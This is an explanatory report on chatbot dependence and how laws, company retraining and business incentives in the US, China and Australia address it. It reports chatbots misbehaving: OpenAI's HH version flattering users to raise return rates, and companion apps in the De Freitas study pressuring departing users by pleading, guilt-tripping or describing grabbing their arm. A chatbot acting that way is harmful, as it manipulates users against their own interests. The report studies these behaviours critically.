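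Apps will get most of their age information from the phone or computer. A separate California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to give apps an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). A teenager using a parent's tablet will probably count as an adult. On the web, where this signal may be missing, companies will have to follow regulations that the state's attorney general was due to finish by the end of 2026. The draft allowed companies to use facial age estimates and identity documents, but not to rely on users stating their own age. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation.

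China already restricts minors more tightly in one respect, since it bars providers from offering them virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must also have a "minor mode" with an optional time limit, and must let guardians see a summary of a child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The national rules don't set a number of hours, and neither they nor the American laws cap an adult's use.

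The Chinese rules are also the only ones here that tie a measure to detected dependence. When a provider finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, it must show a pop-up or similar notice that the replies come from an AI. This resembles a gambling operator's duty to act on signs of harm, but the rules don't list any signs, so a provider could detect few cases by barely checking. Two other provisions reduce this risk. Providers must be able to warn users about over-dependence, and large ones must submit safety assessments that cover how long people use the service. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can also order a service to stop.

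### Changing what the chatbot says

A gambling site can message a customer about her play without changing the slot machine, but a chatbot company can also change how its product responds during a conversation. OpenAI did this in October 2025 by retraining ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wrote guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations, trained the model on them and then measured how often the model's answers fell short.

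In OpenAI's example of the result, a user tells ChatGPT that they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is glad they enjoy the conversation, but it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. That question might help someone think about what is missing elsewhere, but it also invites another message.

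OpenAI's headline claim was that undesired answers had become 65% to 80% less common. It measured the change in three ways.

| Topic | Fall in undesired answers, real conversations | Fall according to clinicians, difficult test cases | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
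| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians saw a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the headline figure of 80%. In their test, the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers on emotional reliance than GPT-4o. The two figures are compatible because the clinicians judged deliberately difficult cases and used GPT-4o as the baseline, while the other two columns compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released that August. The 80% also depends on OpenAI's own definition of a bad answer, and the company didn't publish the underlying rates, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%.

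None of these numbers measures what happened to the users. If a user tells the chatbot that he would rather talk to it than to his friends, and it answers the way OpenAI wants, the conversation counts as a success. He might ring a friend the next day, or he might find the chatbot so understanding that he keeps talking to it until two in the morning. To learn which is more common, OpenAI would have to follow users and ask them about sleep, friends and control over their use, as it did in its study with MIT. OpenAI has, however, added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, which should make it harder for a later version to get worse unnoticed.

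OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. It does this based on what people write, so the measure could in principle reach the man with the suspicious neighbours. False alarms matter less than they would for a spending limit or a call to someone's family, because a person flagged by mistake can keep talking. But someone attached to a particular model may notice at once that a different one is answering.

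Lawmakers have also begun to regulate what chatbots say to minors. Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. New York's second chatbot law goes further. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery, unprompted questions about feelings and any suggestion of a personal relationship. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

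Some of these bans are broad. One covers output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human or alive. This seems to rule out most roleplay, including a 15-year-old's detective story in which the chatbot plays the inspector. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says that several categories are vague or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

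Another ban could make harm harder to detect. It bars chatbots from using what a minor told them about their well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to build a relationship with the minor. But a system that can't use old messages can't recognise a girl who has come back after vowing to quit or, more seriously, a boy who mentioned suicide the night before. California exempts information necessary for a child's safety from its memory limit, but the New York text does not. A separate monitoring system might escape the ban, because the law covers features of the chatbot itself, but a cautious company might not take the risk.

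### Crisis lines, parents and emergency contacts

In gambling, the best results came from trained staff phoning gamblers who had lost heavily. None of these laws requires anything similar for chatbot users who seem dependent, and they involve other people mainly in emergencies.

SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report how many referrals they made each year, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. This number will measure how often the protocol ran, but not whether anyone called the crisis line or felt better afterwards.

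Adam's Law requires a stronger step if there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. Companies must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but under the law's text they can choose the crisis line instead. Children with linked accounts must know in advance that a parent may hear about such messages. This warning is fair to the child, though it will probably make some teenagers write less openly.

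China applies a similar duty to adults. Users must give the provider details such as a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If a user's life is clearly at risk, or they are facing a major financial loss, the provider must step in and alert that contact. This is the strongest form of human contact in any of these laws, and the most harmful when the system is wrong. A company that used Moore and colleagues' software and contacted a relative after every message labelled as suicidal would be wrong about one time in seven, and probably more often among ordinary users.

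A chatbot company could phone users who seem too attached, long before an emergency. At the pace of the Swedish calls to heavy gamblers, calling the roughly 1.2 million users whom OpenAI estimates to be emotionally reliant would occupy 450 to 670 employees for a year. That is a large team, but a possible one for a company of OpenAI's size. A harder problem is that many of the people called would be well, and would learn from the call that the company had been analysing their private conversations.

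### Trials that nobody seems to have published

No published controlled trial seems to have measured how chatbot break reminders, time limits or OpenAI's retrained answers affect later use, dependence or loneliness. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest, but it tested a design choice rather than a company's safeguard.

Other trials have assigned people to use a chatbot, so their results can show how regular use affects people but not what happens when something interrupts it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared a chatbot with word games, participants took time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done each day's task. In the first week, the researchers also sent daily reminders to do it. For the chatbot group, these reminders encouraged use, which is the opposite of what California requires.

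A company could easily run a suitable trial by randomly showing some users a reminder after 45 minutes, others after two hours and others none, then surveying them all a month later. Norsk Tipping did much the same with gambling breaks of different lengths. OpenAI said it would keep tuning the timing of its reminders, so it probably has some data on what people do after seeing one. It mentions the reminders in its October 2025 report but gives no results.

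In gambling, pop-ups stopped very few players, and most of the effect of longer breaks disappeared once the trial ended, which is a reason to expect modest results from similar measures in chatbots. A chatbot conversation could be easier to leave than a slot machine because it has natural pauses, but it may be harder to leave for a person who believes that someone is waiting for them. A chatbot trial would need to ask people whether they had moved to another app.

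### Losing a companion

Someone like Callum may feel that he has lost a girlfriend when he hits a chatbot limit, whereas a gambler who hits a limit loses access to a game. The best-known case is Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users described the chatbot as intimate, understanding and always there. They reported an intense sense of loss when new policies or technical changes suddenly altered or ended the relationship. The study looked for harm from emotional dependence, so it can't show how many users feel this way.

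When a company cuts off a user's access, the people most at risk may be those whom the chatbot both helps and harms. The same article describes work by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Cutting them off may end the problematic use but bring back the loneliness. Someone who is thinking about suicide and confides only in a chatbot could be in real danger if they lost access to it.

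The new laws may cause many sudden changes at once. On 1 July 2027, a 14-year-old in California whose companion chatbot has remembered her for two years may find that it no longer does, unless a parent turns its memory back on. If it used to act as a boyfriend, it will have to stop. The change is milder for users aged 16 and over, because the company may store their old chats for them to continue. Companies have almost ten months to prepare. In New York, they have about nine weeks between the signing of the law and the day it takes effect. Neither law requires companies to make the change gradually.

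Under China's rules, a provider that closes a service must tell users in advance if it can, and users have the right to copy their chat history. The duty to give notice does not cover updates that change a companion's personality, though for some users such a change may be much like the service ending.

This is a reason to warn a 14-year-old several weeks before limiting her simulated boyfriend, explain that the rules have changed and that she has done nothing wrong, and reduce the chatbot's memory and hours in steps. It is not a good argument for leaving her with it. It is unknown whether a gradual change is kinder. Companies could find out before July by randomly assigning users to have the limits introduced at different speeds, then asking them a month later how they are sleeping and whom they have been talking to.

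## Whether chatbot companies face the same conflict of interest

A gambling operator earns money when customers lose, so helping them cut their losses reduces its revenue. A chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply, so on some plans its heaviest users may be its least profitable. Whether it gains from someone who talks to a character for three hours a night depends on how that person pays and how long they keep using the service.

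### What another hour of use is worth

| How the service earns money | Effect of one more hour of use |
|---|---|
| Gambling losses | More revenue, on average |
| Flat subscription | A cost, unless it makes the user less likely to cancel |
| Advertising | Room for more ads, minus the cost of the replies |
| Usage charges or extra quota | More revenue |
| In-app purchases | More chances to sell something |

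ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan that also carries ads, costs $8 a month in the US (Fortune, 2026). Suppose Callum and a casual user who chats for ten minutes a day both buy it. OpenAI's full accounts aren't public, so the other figures here are assumptions: an hour of chat costs the company 5 cents and brings in 2 cents from ads, the casual user cancels after three months, and Callum stays for a year.

profit = months × (price − hours per month × (cost per hour − ad revenue per hour))

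| | Casual user | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per month | 5 | 90 |
| Profit per month without ads | $7.75 | $3.50 |
| Profit per month with ads | $7.85 | $5.30 |
| Total profit without ads | $23.25 | $42.00 |
| Total profit with ads | $23.55 | $63.60 |

Callum earns the company less each month but more in total, because he doesn't cancel. Without ads, though, if an hour of computing cost more than about 9 cents, the company would lose money on him every month and would be better off if he left. If ads brought in more than the replies cost, every extra hour would add to profit, as it does in a casino. But Callum's extra hour might be worth only a cent or two, while Marta can lose £50 in a few minutes. A flat price also means that revenue can't be concentrated among a few heavy users the way gambling revenue may be.

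OpenAI uses most of these models at once. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business plans, advertising, and usage-based charges to developers. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). Advertising was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure extrapolates from a single peak day, so the lower one is probably more representative and puts ads at about 4% of revenue.

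That share could grow quickly, because advertising revenue was running at only $1 billion a year at the end of August. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans (Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so roughly 11 users in 12 pay nothing. A free user who chats all evening only costs the company money unless he later subscribes or sees ads, so advertising gives the company a reason to want free users to chat for longer.

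Usage charges create a conflict closer to the one in gambling. When OpenAI corrected a billing error in November, it warned subscribers that their quotas for its GPT-6.2 Astra model would run out 40% faster. InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) points out that active users would have to buy extra usage more often or move to a more expensive plan. Many of these users are probably programmers with work to finish. But someone who uses up their quota at midnight and pays to keep talking to a simulated girlfriend is doing something similar to what Marta does when she deposits another £50.

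Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, depends much less on consumers. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Companion apps depend on consumers the most. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says they earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads. They therefore have the most to lose if lonely users find companionship elsewhere.

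### How return rates influenced ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence that usage targets have affected a chatbot's design comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

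OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and picked the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then tried these on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day when they used it. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

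Users immediately complained about the flattery, and OpenAI decided to withdraw HH within two days. It found that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. But it went back to a March version that was also sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with users too readily). The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, so engagement wasn't the only reason a flattering model stayed in use.

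This account doesn't show that OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent. A high return rate can mean a product is useful, as it is for Ruth, who returns to her detective stories every night. But Callum's returns count as the same kind of success. A survey comparing users who tried HH with those who had another version would have given OpenAI evidence about harm as well as popularity.

OpenAI's safety researchers also struggled to get a protective feature adopted. After their study with MIT linked heavy use to dependence, some of them suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' concerns about the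 study were reasonable, but a reminder that users can dismiss is a small imposition and needs less evidence than a restriction would.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. This is evidence that the company doesn't always put usage first. In October, however, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that target by attracting new people, without anyone chatting for longer, but the target also gives it an incentive to make existing users less likely to skip a day.

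The financial pressure has since increased. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was about 20% below its own target, and the company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A safety measure that lowers usage by a few per cent would be harder to approve now than in a year of strong growth.

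### When users try to say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether six companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read the 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional pressure to stay.

They found such pressure in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The sixth app, the wellness service Flourish, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as real, although software wrote them. The replies came from the real apps but may not be typical of what a long-standing user gets.

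The researchers then tested whether such replies work on people. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
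|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to go, often politely, so some of the extra engagement came from people who were still trying to leave.

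The experiment shows that a single sentence can delay a goodbye by up to a minute and a half, but it doesn't show that such sentences make people dependent. The sentences may not be profitable either. On a flat subscription, another 82 seconds of chat is a small cost, so the company would gain only if users saw more ads or stayed subscribed longer. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

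The results also don't establish that anyone designed the replies to retain users. Users often create Character.AI's characters, and a language model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce a clingy goodbye without being told to. But the results for Flourish suggest that a company can prevent such replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app is not enough evidence to determine whether its business model made the difference.

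### Is less time a success?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that it won't put ads in Claude, partly because ads would reward it for how long people use Claude and how often they return. It argues that the most useful conversation may be a short one.

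Neither company backs its position with usage data. Useful figures would include how often a company has kept a change that made users return less often, or how many people who cut back were glad they had. Anthropic's position is also easier to hold when business customers provide most of the revenue, because a company that earns little from lonely people's chats has less reason to prolong them. That doesn't make the position insincere. But the promise isn't permanent, since Anthropic says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy.

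Anthropic's legal form offers some further protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This lets directors accept lower revenue for the sake of users, though it doesn't specify how much lower.

### Who can check

Outsiders can hardly test these statements, because the companies hold the chat logs, write the classifiers and decide what to publish. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, in addition to the 0.15% who seemed too attached. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The figures aren't directly comparable, because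 most people prone to delusions won't show signs of them to a chatbot in a given week. Only someone with access to the conversations could find out how many cases OpenAI's method misses.

Researchers can get real usage data by working with a company, as MIT did with OpenAI, but the company can refuse. Without a company's help, they can ask users to donate chats, read court documents or test the product from outside. De Freitas and colleagues tested apps from outside, which needs nobody's permission, and found behaviour that the apps' owners hadn't advertised. This method can't show how often real users encounter that behaviour or what happens to them afterwards.

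Regulators can demand more information from companies. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and reduce harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry also covers how the companies make money from engagement and what they do with sensitive conversations, according to Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*. These are the right questions to ask about a conflict of interest. But the companies send their answers to the FTC, so researchers and the public depend on what it releases. The questions about harm also concern young people, so the inquiry could overlook adults such as the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him.

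Australia requires companies to report more regularly. Under its online safety code, they must file annual compliance reports, handle complaints and answer the regulator's questions promptly, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*). The code deals mainly with harmful content, such as material that encourages self-harm, and has few rules about dependence, so a company could report fully and still reveal little about users like Callum.

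Lawsuits can reveal information that companies wouldn't volunteer. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. California's companion chatbot law also lets people sue if they are harmed by a violation. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they start only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Proposals for outside control

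Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, and they couldn't prove they had done so just by following a list of specific rules. Such a duty could cover the man with the suspicious neighbours, whom time limits and break reminders miss. But a company couldn't know in advance what it might be liable for, such as whether it has to interrupt Callum after an hour or whether that would be cruel. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that pressure for certainty led Britain to turn a planned broad duty for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules. They suggest that courts could limit the duty with familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness. The English gambling cases show that courts may then limit it so much that it rarely helps anyone.

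A second approach treats companion chatbots as a threat to public health. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) contrasts the light regulation of information technology with the testing of medical products, which takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a device. It argues that a health framework would justify banning minors from AI companions and removing addictive features. But chatbots change much faster than medicines, so a seven-year trial would test a product that no longer existed. OpenAI, for example, withdrew HH after two days. The evidence of harm is also much weaker than a medical regulator would normally want before banning something that some people find helpful. Brookings replies that waiting for certainty about social media seriously harmed children. That is a reasonable argument for taking precautions with children,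 but it gives little guidance on adults.

Independent audits would address the problem of companies checking themselves. In Undark, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society call for records of when a chatbot detected a risk, what it tried to do and where that failed, so that outside reviewers could help fix the gaps. But these records would omit people at risk whom the system missed. To find them, auditors would also have to analyse the private chats of unflagged users, most of whom have no problem.

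Giving researchers access to chat logs, as Moore and colleagues want, raises the same privacy problem on a larger scale. Researchers could more safely survey users who agree to take part and have the company supply only counts, such as hours of use and the number of messages a classifier flagged. The researchers could write the classifier themselves so that the company wouldn't control the definition of harm. However, people ashamed of their use may refuse to take part.

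Checking for a conflict of interest may require much less personal data than measuring harm. The most revealing records in the New York Times investigation were the test results for HH and one team's objections to it. A regulator could require companies to keep such records for every major update, including the effect on return rates and any warnings from safety staff. Companies would object that the results are trade secrets, which is a good reason for the regulator to keep them confidential. Companies might also stop putting warnings in writing, so the regulator would need the power to interview staff.
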